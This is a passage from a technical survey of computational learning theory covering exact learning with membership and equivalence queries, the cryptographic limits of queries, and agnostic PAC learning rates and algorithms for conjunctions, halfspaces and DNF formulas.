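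Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a human expert could plausibly answer membership queries, but equivalence queries are harder to justify and are best regarded as a mathematical convenience. A PAC learner can replace them with random examples. In place of the i-th equivalence query, it draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

examples and checks the hypothesis on them. Any mistake is a counterexample. If there are no mistakes, the learner stops and outputs the hypothesis. A hypothesis with error above ε passes the i-th check with probability at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first check takes 37 examples, and eleven checks take about 790 in total. Because an exact learner can use any counterexample, it does not matter which ones D produces. Every efficient exact learner therefore gives an efficient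 PAC learner with membership queries.

A PAC-learnable class C can be hard to learn exactly if the learner may propose only members of C. Suppose each concept labels exactly one n-bit string positive. Angluin showed that a PAC learner needs a number of examples linear in n, but an exact learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each wrong guess may rule out only one string. If the learner could propose that every string is negative, the first counterexample would reveal the target.

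A learner that may propose any hypothesis can propose the majority vote of the concepts that fit the answers so far. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of those concepts, so log₂|C| equivalence queries are enough. For DNF formulas with ten terms over 20 variables, that is at most 317 queries. The difficulty is again computation, because computing the vote can take exponential time.

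### Monotone DNF formulas

A monotone DNF formula contains no negations. From random examples, these formulas are essentially as hard to learn as all DNF formulas, because a learner can remove negations by doubling the number of variables. It gives each variable xᵢ a partner zᵢ with the opposite value, and writes zᵢ in place of ¬xᵢ. For example,

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃)

becomes

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (z₁ ∧ x₃).

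The learner can itself add the negation of each variable to every random example as a new variable. Any DNF formula can be written without negations over this larger set of variables, so an algorithm that learns monotone DNF formulas under every distribution would also learn all DNF formulas.

This argument fails if the monotone learner makes queries. It might query an input where x₁ and z₁ are both 0 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The monotone formula above is false on this input, but no input to the original formula corresponds to it, because x₁ and ¬x₁ cannot both be false. Queries to the original formula cannot determine the answer either, because adding the term x₂ ∧ x₃ to the original would not change its value on any input but would make the monotone version true on this one.

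Angluin adapted an algorithm from Valiant's 1984 paper to learn monotone DNF formulas with queries.

1. Start with the hypothesis "always no."
2. Make an equivalence query. The hypothesis contains only terms of the target, so any counterexample is a positive input that the hypothesis labels no.
3. Change each 1 in the counterexample to 0 in turn, making a membership query each time. Keep the change if the label is still yes, and undo it otherwise.
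4. Add the AND of the variables that are still 1 to the hypothesis, and return to step 2.

When step 3 ends, changing any remaining 1 to 0 would change the label to no, so the remaining 1s mark exactly the variables of one term. The term is new, because changing 1s to 0s cannot make a monotone hypothesis true. The table shows a run on the target (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅).

| Input | Label | What the learner does |
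|---|---|---|
| 11111 | yes | Receives this as the first counterexample |
| 01111 | yes | Keeps x₁ = 0 |
| 00111 | yes | Keeps x₂ = 0 |
| 00011 | no | Restores x₃ = 1 |
| 00101 | no | Restores x₄ = 1 |
| 00110 | no | Restores x₅ = 1 and adds x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 11010 | yes | Receives this as the second counterexample |
| 01010 | no | Restores x₁ = 1 |
| 10010 | no | Restores x₂ = 1 |
| 11000 | yes | Keeps x₄ = 0 and adds x₁ ∧ x₂ |

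A third equivalence query confirms the answer. With s terms and n variables, the algorithm makes at most s + 1 equivalence queries and sn membership queries. For ten terms over 20 variables, a PAC learner therefore needs at most 200 membership queries and about 790 random examples at the same ε and δ.

Exact learning requires both kinds of query. According to *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, the task takes exponential time with equivalence queries alone. Angluin showed that membership queries are also not enough without counterexamples. Her hard targets have the form

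(x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ) ∨ T,

where T contains one variable from each pair. The term T changes the label of only one input, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities for that input.

### Automata and decision trees

Kearns and Valiant showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, finite automata, whose only memory is their current state, are hard to learn from random examples. An algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 learns them exactly using membership and equivalence queries, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

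The algorithm relies on the fact that two strings lead to different states of the smallest automaton exactly when some continuation gives them different labels. Suppose the target accepts strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. The learner queries the empty string and 0, which are labeled yes, and 1, 10 and 11, which are labeled no. Two states are enough to fit these labels, so the learner proposes an automaton that accepts every string without a 1.

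The string 111 is a counterexample. The learner had assigned 1 and 11 to the same state, but adding another 1 to each gives 11, labeled no, and 111, labeled yes, so 1 and 11 must lead to different states. With a few more queries, the learner works out how the three states are connected, and its next equivalence query succeeds. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the number of equivalence queries is at most the number of states.

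Nader Bshouty showed in the 1990s that decision trees are also exactly learnable in polynomial time with both kinds of query. A later proof generalizes the automaton algorithm by having the learner look for linearly independent rows of a table instead of distinct states. The table holds the tree's values, with a row for each setting of the first few variables and a column for each setting of the rest. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the table is the sum of at most s simpler tables, one for each leaf labeled 1. Each simpler table has 1s exactly where the row and the column both agree with the path to its leaf, so its rank is at most 1. The whole table then has rank at most s, and every row is therefore a linear combination of some s rows.

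### DNF formulas with few terms

An automaton that reads the input from left to right can evaluate a k-term DNF formula by remembering which terms could still be true. This works even when the terms overlap and the formula is not a simple sum of them. The automaton needs about n · 2^k states, so the automaton algorithm learns k-term DNF formulas in time polynomial in n and 2^k. Avrim Blum and Steven Rudich had already achieved this running time by another method in 1992. This time is polynomial in n when k is about log n, whereas the n^(O(k)) method without queries is polynomial only for constant k. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) proves that membership queries are essential if the learner's hypotheses must be DNF formulas, because no such learner can learn DNF formulas with O(log n) terms in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone.

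Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025) improved this bound for the first time in more than thirty years in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*. Their algorithm takes poly(n) · 2^(Õ(√k)) time, so it can handle (log n)² terms in polynomial time, ignoring smaller factors. For a million variables, log₂ n is about 20, so (log₂ n)² is about 400.

The algorithm represents the formula as a polynomial threshold function. If every term has at most 2k literals, Chebyshev polynomials give a degree of about √k, but longer terms can raise the degree to about k. Adding a fixed list of extra features does not help, because any list that works for every k-term DNF formula must contain at least 2^(Ω(k)) features. The learner therefore uses queries to build features for the particular target formula.

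Suppose the learner has an input that makes exactly one of the formula's k terms true. The learner flips each bit in turn, asks for the new label, and notes which flips change it to no. All of those bits belong to the term. Flipping another of the term's bits can leave the label at yes only by making another term true, and each other term can cause this for at most one bit. The learner therefore finds all but at most k − 1 of the term's literals. The AND of the literals it finds, called a stem, becomes a new feature, so only the few missing literals are left to represent.

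Finding an input that makes only one term true is difficult. Blum and Rudich's random search succeeds with probability 2^(−O(k)), so the learner must repeat it about 2^(O(k)) times. Alman and colleagues showed that the search can stop earlier, once the terms still true are similar enough for the learner to extract a usable stem. This happens with probability 2^(−Õ(√k)). A binary search like the one for juntas then finds the variables missing from each stem. To combine the features, the learner uses Winnow, an algorithm for halfspaces that needs only a few more equivalence queries when the number of features doubles.

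The table compares running times under every distribution. For formulas with more than about n^(2/3) terms, Klivans and Servedio's algorithm is faster and needs no queries.

| Class | Random examples only | With membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| k-juntas | about n^k | poly(n, 2^k) |
| Monotone DNF, polynomially many terms | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) | polynomial |
| Decision trees with s leaves | n^(O(log s)) | poly(n, s) |
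| Finite automata | not polynomial, under cryptographic assumptions | polynomial |
| DNF with k terms, k constant or slowly growing | n^(O(k)) | poly(n) · 2^(Õ(√k)) |
| DNF with n terms | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) |

### Searching for large Fourier coefficients

When the distribution is uniform, queries make DNF formulas with any number of terms learnable in polynomial time. The method starts with an algorithm that finds all the large Fourier coefficients of a function without examining the 2ⁿ of them individually. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour developed this algorithm in the early 1990s, based on a cryptographic technique of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin.

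The learner starts with all the coefficients in one group. It splits them into those whose products contain x₁ and those whose products do not, then splits each of these groups by x₂, and so on. After each split, it estimates the weight of each group, which is the sum of the squared coefficients, and discards groups with too little weight. To find coefficients of size at least 0.1, it needs to keep only groups with weight at least 0.01. There are never more than 100 of these at once, because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. With 100 variables, the learner makes at most about 20,000 estimates before each remaining group contains a single coefficient.

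Membership queries are necessary for estimating the weights. Suppose the learner has split on the first r variables, and let T be the set of those variables that appear in every product in the group. The learner draws two random settings u and v of the first r bits, and one random setting w of the others. It queries both combined inputs and computes

f(u, w) · f(v, w) · (parity of T on u) · (parity of T on v),

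with all values written as 1 or −1. The average of this product over many draws is the weight of the group. To see why, fix w. Averaging f(u, w) times the parity of T over u gives one Fourier coefficient of the function that remains, and using both u and v gives the square of that coefficient. Averaging over w then adds up the squares of all the coefficients in the group. Random examples would almost never supply two inputs with the same w.

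For a parity of 10 out of 1,000 variables, one group has weight 1 at every stage and the others have weight 0. The search therefore keeps only one group at each stage and finds the right set, although there are about 10²³ sets of ten variables.

Kushilevitz and Mansour used their algorithm to learn decision trees. The condition for reaching a leaf is a product of factors such as (1 + x₁)/2 and (1 − x₂)/2, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 1, so the total for a tree with s leaves is at most s. The squares of the tree's coefficients smaller than ε/s add up to at most ε, so the learner can ignore those coefficients.

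### Adding boosting to learn DNF formulas

For DNF formulas, the corresponding total can be exponentially large. For example, it grows like 1.5ⁿ for (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ). Jackson's 1997 algorithm avoids this problem because it needs to find only one large coefficient at a time.

For any DNF formula with s terms and any distribution, some parity or its negation has error at most 1/2 − 1/(4s + 2), which is about 0.476 for ten terms. If the formula is true much less or much more than half the time, a constant meets this bound, and constants are parities of no variables, or their negations. Otherwise, some term is true on at least a fraction 1/s of the positive inputs and on none of the negative ones. Written as a function that is 1 when the term is true and 0 otherwise, this term equals an average of parities of subsets of its variables, some with their signs reversed. At least one of those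 parities must therefore agree or disagree with the formula noticeably more than half the time.

Under the uniform distribution, this parity corresponds to a large Fourier coefficient, so Kushilevitz and Mansour's search finds it. Boosting then requires a good parity under a new distribution D′. This parity corresponds to a large Fourier coefficient of the product of f(x) and the weight 2ⁿD′(x), whose values need not be 1 or −1. Jackson extended the search to such functions. The learner can compute the weight of any input by querying its label and evaluating the earlier hypotheses. Freund's boosting method keeps the weights below a polynomial in 1/ε, so random sampling still gives accurate estimates. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

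The same algorithm does not work for an arbitrary D. The initial weights 2ⁿD(x) could be exponentially large, and the learner cannot compute them. As of February 2026, *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* still reported that every known efficient classical algorithm for learning DNF formulas under the uniform distribution needs membership queries. Without queries, the best known running time is n^(O(log(n/ε))).

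Queries also help a learner with functions of k halfspaces. In 2012, Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka published an algorithm that uses queries to learn these functions in (n/ε)^(O(k)) time under the uniform distribution. For constant k, it runs in polynomial time even at an error of 1/n, while the low-degree algorithm does not.

### Why queries do not rescue DNF formulas under every distribution

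The doubling argument for monotone DNF formulas broke down because the learner could ask about inputs that never occur. A reduction can survive such queries if the new formula has a fixed, known value on all of them. For example, we can give each occurrence of a variable its own copy. If a variable has three copies a, b and c, we add the terms

(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (c ∧ ¬a),

which make the formula true whenever the copies differ. If the learner queries an input where they differ, the answer is always yes. If they all agree, the input corresponds to an original one, whose label we can request. Each copy occurs only three times in the new formula. DNF formulas in which every variable occurs at most three times are therefore as hard to learn with queries as all DNF formulas. Thomas Hancock showed that two occurrences per variable are easy.

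Angluin and Kharitonov applied the same idea in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), using digital signatures to make membership queries useless. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions that polynomial-size circuits cannot invert.

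If an algorithm can use membership queries to learn DNF formulas under every distribution, we can use that algorithm to learn DNF formulas from random examples alone.

1. Generate a secret key and a public key.
2. Sign each random input x. Give A a longer input made up of x, its signature and a step-by-step record of the signature check, with the same label as x.
3. If A queries an input with an invalid signature or an incorrect record, answer yes. If the signature and the record are valid and x has already appeared as an example, answer with its known label.
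4. To classify a new input, sign it, add the record and apply the hypothesis that A produced.

These answers are consistent with a DNF formula that is true when f(x) is true or when the signature or record is invalid. Each step of the check involves only a few bits, so a short term can detect each possible mistake. The only queries we cannot answer are those that contain a valid signature on an input we have not signed. If A often made such queries, it would be forging signatures.

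So if these one-way functions exist, DNF formulas are either learnable in polynomial time without queries or not learnable in polynomial time even with them. The theorem's claim about learning without queries applies only to distributions that polynomial-size circuits can generate. The theorem does not prove that DNF formulas are hard to learn, but evidence from random k-SAT suggests that random examples are not enough, in which case queries are not enough either.

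The theorem is consistent with Jackson's algorithm because uniformly random strings almost never contain valid signatures. The learner also cannot generate typical inputs itself because it lacks the secret key. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with DNF formulas under every distribution the learner can sample from efficiently. The argument does not apply to monotone formulas because they cannot express a signature check.

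If factoring Blum integers is hard, general Boolean formulas and intersections of several automata cannot be learned in polynomial time, even with membership queries. The proof uses encryption systems that appear to be secure even against an attacker who can have other messages decrypted. Requesting a decryption amounts to making a membership query. A single automaton can be learned in polynomial time with queries, and so can formulas in which each variable appears only once, but ANDs of three such formulas are already hard under the same assumption.

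If a learner must output a DNF formula, the weaker assumption that RP ≠ NP is enough to rule out learning DNF formulas in polynomial time, even with queries. Servedio cites a 2009 result of Vitaly Feldman for this.

### Inputs that a person cannot label

In practice, a person or an experiment has to supply the answers, and the inputs the learner chooses may make no sense. For example, binary search between a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 would produce blends that are neither. Angluin raised a similar objection in 1988. A doctor can classify real X-rays of possible tumors, but a learning system may be unable to create realistic ones with exactly the features its question requires. She suggested that questions in a higher-level language, such as whether every case with certain features is positive, might be more reasonable.

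Some algorithms can learn despite missing answers. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* gives a method that learns monotone DNF formulas exactly with an expected O(sn²) queries when half of the membership queries are expected to go unanswered. But the method assumes that answers go missing at random, whereas a human labeler would tend to fail on the unnatural inputs that the algorithm most needs to query.

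Algorithms for geometric classes can depend even more heavily on artificial inputs. Stephen Kwek and Leonard Pitt showed in 1998 how to learn intersections of s halfspaces with membership queries, in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε when the examples are not too close to the boundaries. The negation of a DNF formula is an intersection of halfspaces, but their algorithm does not directly apply to DNF formulas because it can query any point in space, including points with coordinates such as 1/2, where a DNF formula has no value.

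Angluin and Kharitonov also considered learners that may query only meaningful inputs, which can be a small subset of all strings. With this restriction, and under their cryptographic assumptions, even finite automata are no longer learnable in polynomial time.

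## What changes when no concept fits the labels perfectly?

The learners described so far all require some concept in C to agree with every label. Agnostic learning drops this requirement. David Haussler introduced the model in 1992, and Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie developed it into a model of efficient learning in 1994.

D is now a distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and a label, so the same input can appear with different labels. OPT is the lowest error that any concept in C achieves on these pairs. For every D, an agnostic learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most OPT + ε.

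For example, suppose C is the class of conjunctions of two variables, and D is as follows.

| Input | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.4 | yes |
| 10 | 0.3 | yes |
| 01 | 0.2 | no |
| 00 | 0.1 | yes |

The best conjunction is x₁, which is wrong only on 00, so OPT = 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the learner may have error up to 0.15. The elimination algorithm for conjunctions exceeds this limit, with error 0.2. Each of the four literals is false in at least one of the positive examples 11, 10 and 00, so the algorithm deletes them all and labels every input positive.

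The learner may output a hypothesis that isn't a conjunction, such as the rule x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, which has no error here. But the definition doesn't require an error below OPT.

When OPT = 0, the definition is the same as before. Servedio gave labels decided by fair coin flips as a case where learning is impossible. With such labels, OPT is 1/2 and every hypothesis meets the requirement. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, describes the model as learning with adversarial noise. A concept in C sets the labels, and an opponent then changes them on inputs of total probability OPT, choosing whichever inputs do the most damage.

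### Why the number of examples grows from d/ε to d/ε²

An agnostic learner can output the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, a method called empirical risk minimization. For a finite class H,

m = (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ)

examples are enough. With this many, the union bound shows that every concept's error on the sample is probably within ε/2 of its true error. The concept that looks best can then be worse than the true best by at most ε. For conjunctions over 20 variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 5,100 examples, compared with 250 when some conjunction fits every label.

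For infinite classes, the growth function again replaces |H|, and the number of examples needed is of the order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension. If running time does not matter, a class is therefore agnostically learnable exactly when d is finite. This is the same condition as when some concept fits the labels perfectly, but the number of examples now grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

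The square comes from the difficulty of detecting a small bias in a coin. Suppose there is only one input, and C contains the rules "yes" and "no." If one rule is always right, a single example identifies it. But suppose the label is yes either 55 or 45 percent of the time. The worse rule then has error 0.55 and OPT is 0.45, so for any ε below 0.1 the learner has to find out which label is more common.

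In 100 examples, the expected number of yes labels is 55 in one case and 45 in the other. The standard deviation is about 5, so the majority label is misleading about 16 percent of the time. Lowering this to 5 percent takes about 270 examples. In general, if the bias is γ instead of 0.05, the expected counts for m examples differ by 2γm, and the standard deviation is about √m/2. Telling the two cases apart therefore takes at least on the order of 1/γ² examples, as does telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one.

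For a class C of VC dimension d, an opponent can take d inputs that C shatters, make them equally likely, and label each by flipping its own biased coin. The learner must determine most of the biases separately, which takes on the order of d/ε² examples. In the lower bound for correct labels, the opponent had to make some inputs rarer as ε shrank. Here D can stay uniform over the d inputs and only the labels change, so a learner that already knows D needs just as many examples.

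### How the rate depends on OPT

The opponent's labels in this argument are close to coin flips, but fewer examples are enough when OPT is small, because the best concept's mistakes are rare and their number varies less. With 10,000 examples and OPT = 0.01, the best concept makes about 100 mistakes, give or take 10, so the sample gives its error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. With OPT = 0.4, it makes about 4,000 mistakes, give or take 49, so the estimate is about five times less precise.

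The lowest excess error that any learner can guarantee from m examples is of the order

√(OPT · (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

When OPT = 0, only the second term remains, and it is the optimal rate for correct labels. Solving for m gives about d · OPT/ε² + d/ε examples, ignoring the dependence on δ. So if OPT is at most ε, imperfect labels increase the number of examples by at most a constant factor.

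The lower bound goes back to work by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi in the 1990s, but empirical risk minimization does not quite match it. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) proved that for a wide range of OPT, the first term must be larger by a factor of √ln(1/OPT) for any proper learner. They used a class in which each concept labels exactly d of about d/OPT inputs negative, while every example is labeled positive. The best concept is the one whose d negative inputs are least likely to occur. If those inputs are only slightly rarer than the rest, many others will look just as rare in the sample by chance. The most extreme of these chance differences grows with the number of inputs, which accounts for the logarithm. An improper learner avoids this problem because it can label every input positive.

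Hanneke and colleagues also gave an improper learner that avoids this loss unless OPT is very small. It searches for two nearly optimal concepts that often disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so a substantial share of their mistakes occurs there, and the labels fit C better where they agree. The learner uses a separate hypothesis where the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. Its bound has an extra factor of ln⁵(m/d) in the second term.

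Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed that factor, so the formula above now gives the optimal rate for every value of OPT. Their method predicts one hidden label from all the others. A simple version finds the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on a random half of the examples and uses its answer. Over m hidden labels, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best concept by at most the order of √(dm). They coordinated the predictions across all 2^m possible labelings, which lowered the excess to the order of √(dk) + d, where k is the number of mistakes the best concept makes. The constant factor in their final theorem is 200 million, so for halfspaces in 100 dimensions the bound is meaningless with fewer than about 20 billion examples.

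### Turning an ordinary learner into an agnostic one

The classical proof that the same classes are learnable in both models is indirect. It shows that a class is learnable in either model exactly when the sample errors of all its concepts converge uniformly to their true errors. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) gives the first direct conversion of a learner that needs correct labels into an agnostic one.

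1. Draw some inputs and ignore their labels.
2. Run the learner once for every way that concepts in C can label these inputs.
3. Test all the resulting hypotheses on new labeled examples, and output the one with the fewest mistakes.

One of the labelings in step 2 comes from the best concept in C. Those labels are consistent with C, so the learner's guarantee applies, and the learner outputs a hypothesis close to the best concept. An older conversion for online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, uses the same fact. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) points out that this conversion does unnecessary work on many labelings that no concept in C could produce.

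This conversion needs relatively few examples, since the test sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. But it can be extremely slow. Halfspaces in 100 dimensions can label 1,000 points in about 10¹⁴⁰ ways, and the learner has to run once for each.

### Why agnostic conjunctions are as hard as DNF formulas

If an efficient algorithm could agnostically learn conjunctions under every distribution, it could also be used to learn DNF formulas. Suppose a DNF formula with s terms correctly labels every example, and let p be the probability of a positive example. As in Jackson's algorithm, some term is true on at least a fraction 1/s of the positive examples and on no negative ones, so its error is at most p(1 − 1/s). The empty conjunction, which always answers yes, has error 1 − p. Whatever p is, the better of the two has error at most

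1/2 − 1/(4s − 2).

For ten terms, this is about 0.474. An agnostic learner for conjunctions with ε = 0.01 would therefore find a hypothesis with error at most 0.484, and boosting could then reduce the error as far as desired. The labels here are all correct, and they are a problem for the conjunction learner only because no single conjunction fits them.

The evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn is therefore also evidence that conjunctions are hard to learn agnostically, even for improper learners. Ordinary boosting changes the distribution D, but later work by Adam Kalai and colleagues and by Vitaly Feldman extended the argument to a fixed D. According to *Agnostic Learning of Disjunctions on Symmetric Distributions* (2014), if agnostic learning of conjunctions under D takes time T(n, 1/ε), then learning s-term DNF formulas under D takes time poly(n, 1/ε) · T(n, 4s/ε).

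### Halfspaces and the difficulty of beating a guess

Linear programming finds a halfspace that fits every example if there is one. In 2006, Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, and independently Vitaly Feldman and three co-authors, showed that even if some halfspace correctly labels 99 percent of a sample, finding one that correctly labels 51 percent is NP-hard. Always giving the more common label is already correct on at least 50 percent. The hardness result still holds if 99 is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51 by any percentage above 50.

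Feldman, Guruswami, Raghavendra and Yi Wu strengthened this in 2009 by proving that finding a halfspace is just as hard when a conjunction fits 99 percent of the sample. But Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren note in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025) that this does not rule out an efficient learner that outputs another kind of hypothesis.

Amit Daniely's 2016 result applies no matter what kind of hypothesis the learner outputs. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random lists of parity equations from lists in which nearly all the equations have a common solution. Under that assumption, no efficient learner for halfspaces with arbitrary labels can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/n^c for any constant c, even when OPT is an arbitrarily small constant. Stefan Tiegel proved a similar theorem in 2022 by assuming that lattice problems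 are hard. A weak learner can be boosted to any accuracy when the labels are correct, but even weak learning appears to be infeasible for halfspaces with arbitrary labels.

Assumptions of this kind are closely connected to agnostic learning. As in the hardness proofs for DNF formulas, an agnostic learner's error on unseen examples shows whether the labels are related to some concept in C or are coin flips. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, cite a converse from 2018: any algorithm that can distinguish these cases under D can be turned into an agnostic learner for D with only a polynomial increase in running time.

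### The Unique Games Conjecture

Finding the halfspace that agrees with the most examples is an optimization problem. Many results on how closely such problems can be approximated rely on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each constraint involves two variables, and the value of either determines what the other must be. According to the conjecture, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies 99 percent of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than 1 percent. The same is also conjectured for percentages closer to 100 and 0.

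On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, produced by one of its models. The *OpenAI Math Collection* describes the proof as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT and includes a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those from semidefinite programming, a standard technique.

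A 2011 theorem of Ilias Diakonikolas, Ryan O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu assumed the conjecture, unlike the halfspace results from 2006 and 2009 and those of Daniely and Tiegel. It states that for any fixed degree, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a polynomial threshold function that fits 51 percent of a sample, even if another one of the same degree fits 99 percent. With the new proof, the theorem needs only the assumption that P ≠ NP. But in 2018, Arnab Bhattacharyya, Suprovat Ghoshal and Rishi Saket had already proved a stronger version without the conjecture, in which a halfspace fits 99 percent of the sample.

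### Polynomial regression

Most agnostic learning algorithms for hypothesis classes of interest use a method that Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Servedio introduced in the 2000s. Here, the label 1 means yes and −1 means no.

1. Find the polynomial p of degree at most k that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample. Linear programming can do this in n^(O(k)) time.
2. Try different thresholds t between −1 and 1, and choose the one for which the rule "yes when p(x) ≥ t" makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

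To see why this works, suppose the threshold t is chosen uniformly at random from [−1, 1]. If p(x) = 0.4 and the correct label is 1, the rule is wrong when t is above 0.4, which happens with probability 0.3. In general, the probability of a mistake is at most |p(x) − y|/2. Some threshold therefore has a sample error of at most half the average absolute error of p.

Let c be the best concept in C, and suppose that some polynomial q of degree k is within ε of c on average. The distance |c(x) − y| is 2 when c is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it averages 2 · OPT. The distance |q(x) − y| therefore averages at most 2 · OPT + ε. On the sample, the polynomial p has an average distance from the labels no larger than q's. Halving that average gives an error of at most OPT + ε/2, apart from sampling error.

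Absolute error is the right measure because each of c's mistakes adds exactly 2 to it, and halving removes that factor. Each mistake adds 4 to the squared error, so a similar argument guarantees an error of only about 4 · OPT, which is 0.2 if OPT is 0.05. Also, if an input's label is yes 60 percent of the time, the value that minimizes the absolute error is 1, the majority label, but the value that minimizes the squared error is only 0.2.

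Under the uniform distribution, the low-degree algorithm suits classes whose functions have at most ε² of their Fourier weight above some degree k. Polynomials of degree k approximate these functions well on average, so polynomial regression learns the classes agnostically in n^(O(k)) time. Examples include constant-depth circuits and functions of a few halfspaces.

When D is unknown, q must be close to c on every input, because D could put all its probability where q is inaccurate. This is much more demanding than matching the sign of c. The majority of n bits, for example, is a halfspace and therefore the sign of a degree-1 polynomial, but approximating it on every input takes a degree proportional to n. Conjunctions are easier, since Chebyshev polynomials approximate them with degree about √n · log(1/ε). Regression therefore learns conjunctions agnostically in 2^(Õ(√n)) time for constant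 ε.

### A faster algorithm for conjunctions

For years, similar methods seemed unlikely to improve this bound. Ramamohan Paturi had shown in 1992 that no polynomial of degree much below √n approximates a conjunction of n variables on every input. In 2007, Klivans and Alexander Sherstov extended this to features other than products of variables, showing that any fixed list of features whose weighted sums approximate every conjunction must contain at least 2^(Ω(√n)) features.

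Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025; presented at STOC 2026), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, lowered the running time to 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) for constant ε. Their algorithm uses random examples to find a region where a lower degree is enough.

1. Draw n^(1/3) examples, and start again unless all of them are labeled yes. The algorithm is betting that c also accepts all of them.
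2. Mark the positions where all the drawn inputs have the same bit. If the bet is right, every variable in c is marked, because each literal of c is true in every drawn input.
3. Call an input "near" if it differs from the first drawn input in at most n^(2/3) marked positions. Run polynomial regression on the near inputs, and answer no on all others.
4. Repeat these steps many times, and output the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on a new sample.

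If the assumption is right, a near input makes at most n^(2/3) literals of c false. The polynomial only has to work for counts in that range, so a degree of about n^(1/3) is enough. With a million variables and constant ε, the degree is on the order of 100 instead of 1,000.

Answering no on the other inputs does little harm if c correctly accepts few of them. Suppose that, after some draws, more than a fraction ε of the inputs that c correctly accepts are still not near. The next draw from this group is then one of them with probability at least ε. Such an input differs from the first input in more than n^(2/3) marked positions, which all lose their marks. This can happen at most n^(1/3) times before no marks are left. A successful series of draws therefore has probability at least ε^(O(n^(1/3))), and about (1/ε)^(O(n^(1/3))) repetitions suffice to find one. The 2007 lower bound does not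 apply because the region depends on the examples drawn, and the polynomial may be badly wrong outside it.

Diakonikolas and colleagues independently found a similar algorithm for disjunctions, which are equivalent to conjunctions for this purpose. They explain the exponent 1/3 as a compromise between guessing and regression. If r replaces n^(2/3) as the limit on how far an input may differ, guessing takes about (1/ε)^(n/r) attempts and regression takes n^(O(√r)) time. These are roughly equal when r = n^(2/3). Diakonikolas and colleagues also showed that if an error of α · OPT + ε is acceptable, for some α above 1, learning can take 2^(Õ(n^(1/3)/α^(2/3))) time, apart from factors polynomial in 1/ε.

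Chen and colleagues note that their algorithm, combined with boosting, learns DNF formulas with polynomially many terms in 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) time, which matches Klivans and Servedio's bound by a different method. An agnostic learner for conjunctions with a substantially smaller exponent and a similar dependence on ε would therefore improve the best known running time for learning DNF formulas. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026) still relies on the n^(1/3) bound.

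The table compares running times under every distribution, for constant ε.

| Class | Correct labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | polynomial | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) |
| Parities | polynomial | 2^(O(n/log n)) |
| Halfspaces | polynomial | not polynomial even for weak learning, under assumptions about random constraints or lattices |

### Why queries stop helping under every distribution

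With correct labels, membership queries make monotone DNF formulas, decision trees and finite automata efficiently learnable under every distribution. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured that queries give no such advantage in agnostic learning, and Feldman proved the conjecture. Suppose an algorithm A uses queries to learn a concept class C agnostically under every distribution. The following procedure uses A to learn C from random examples alone.

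1. Draw a sample large enough that every hypothesis A might output has nearly the same error on the sample as under D.
2. If an input appears with both labels, delete its examples in pairs, one of each label, until at most one label remains. Every hypothesis is wrong on exactly one example in each pair, so this does not change which hypothesis is best.
3. Run A on the uniform distribution over the remaining examples. If A queries an input in the sample, give it the label from the sample. If it queries any other input, answer no.

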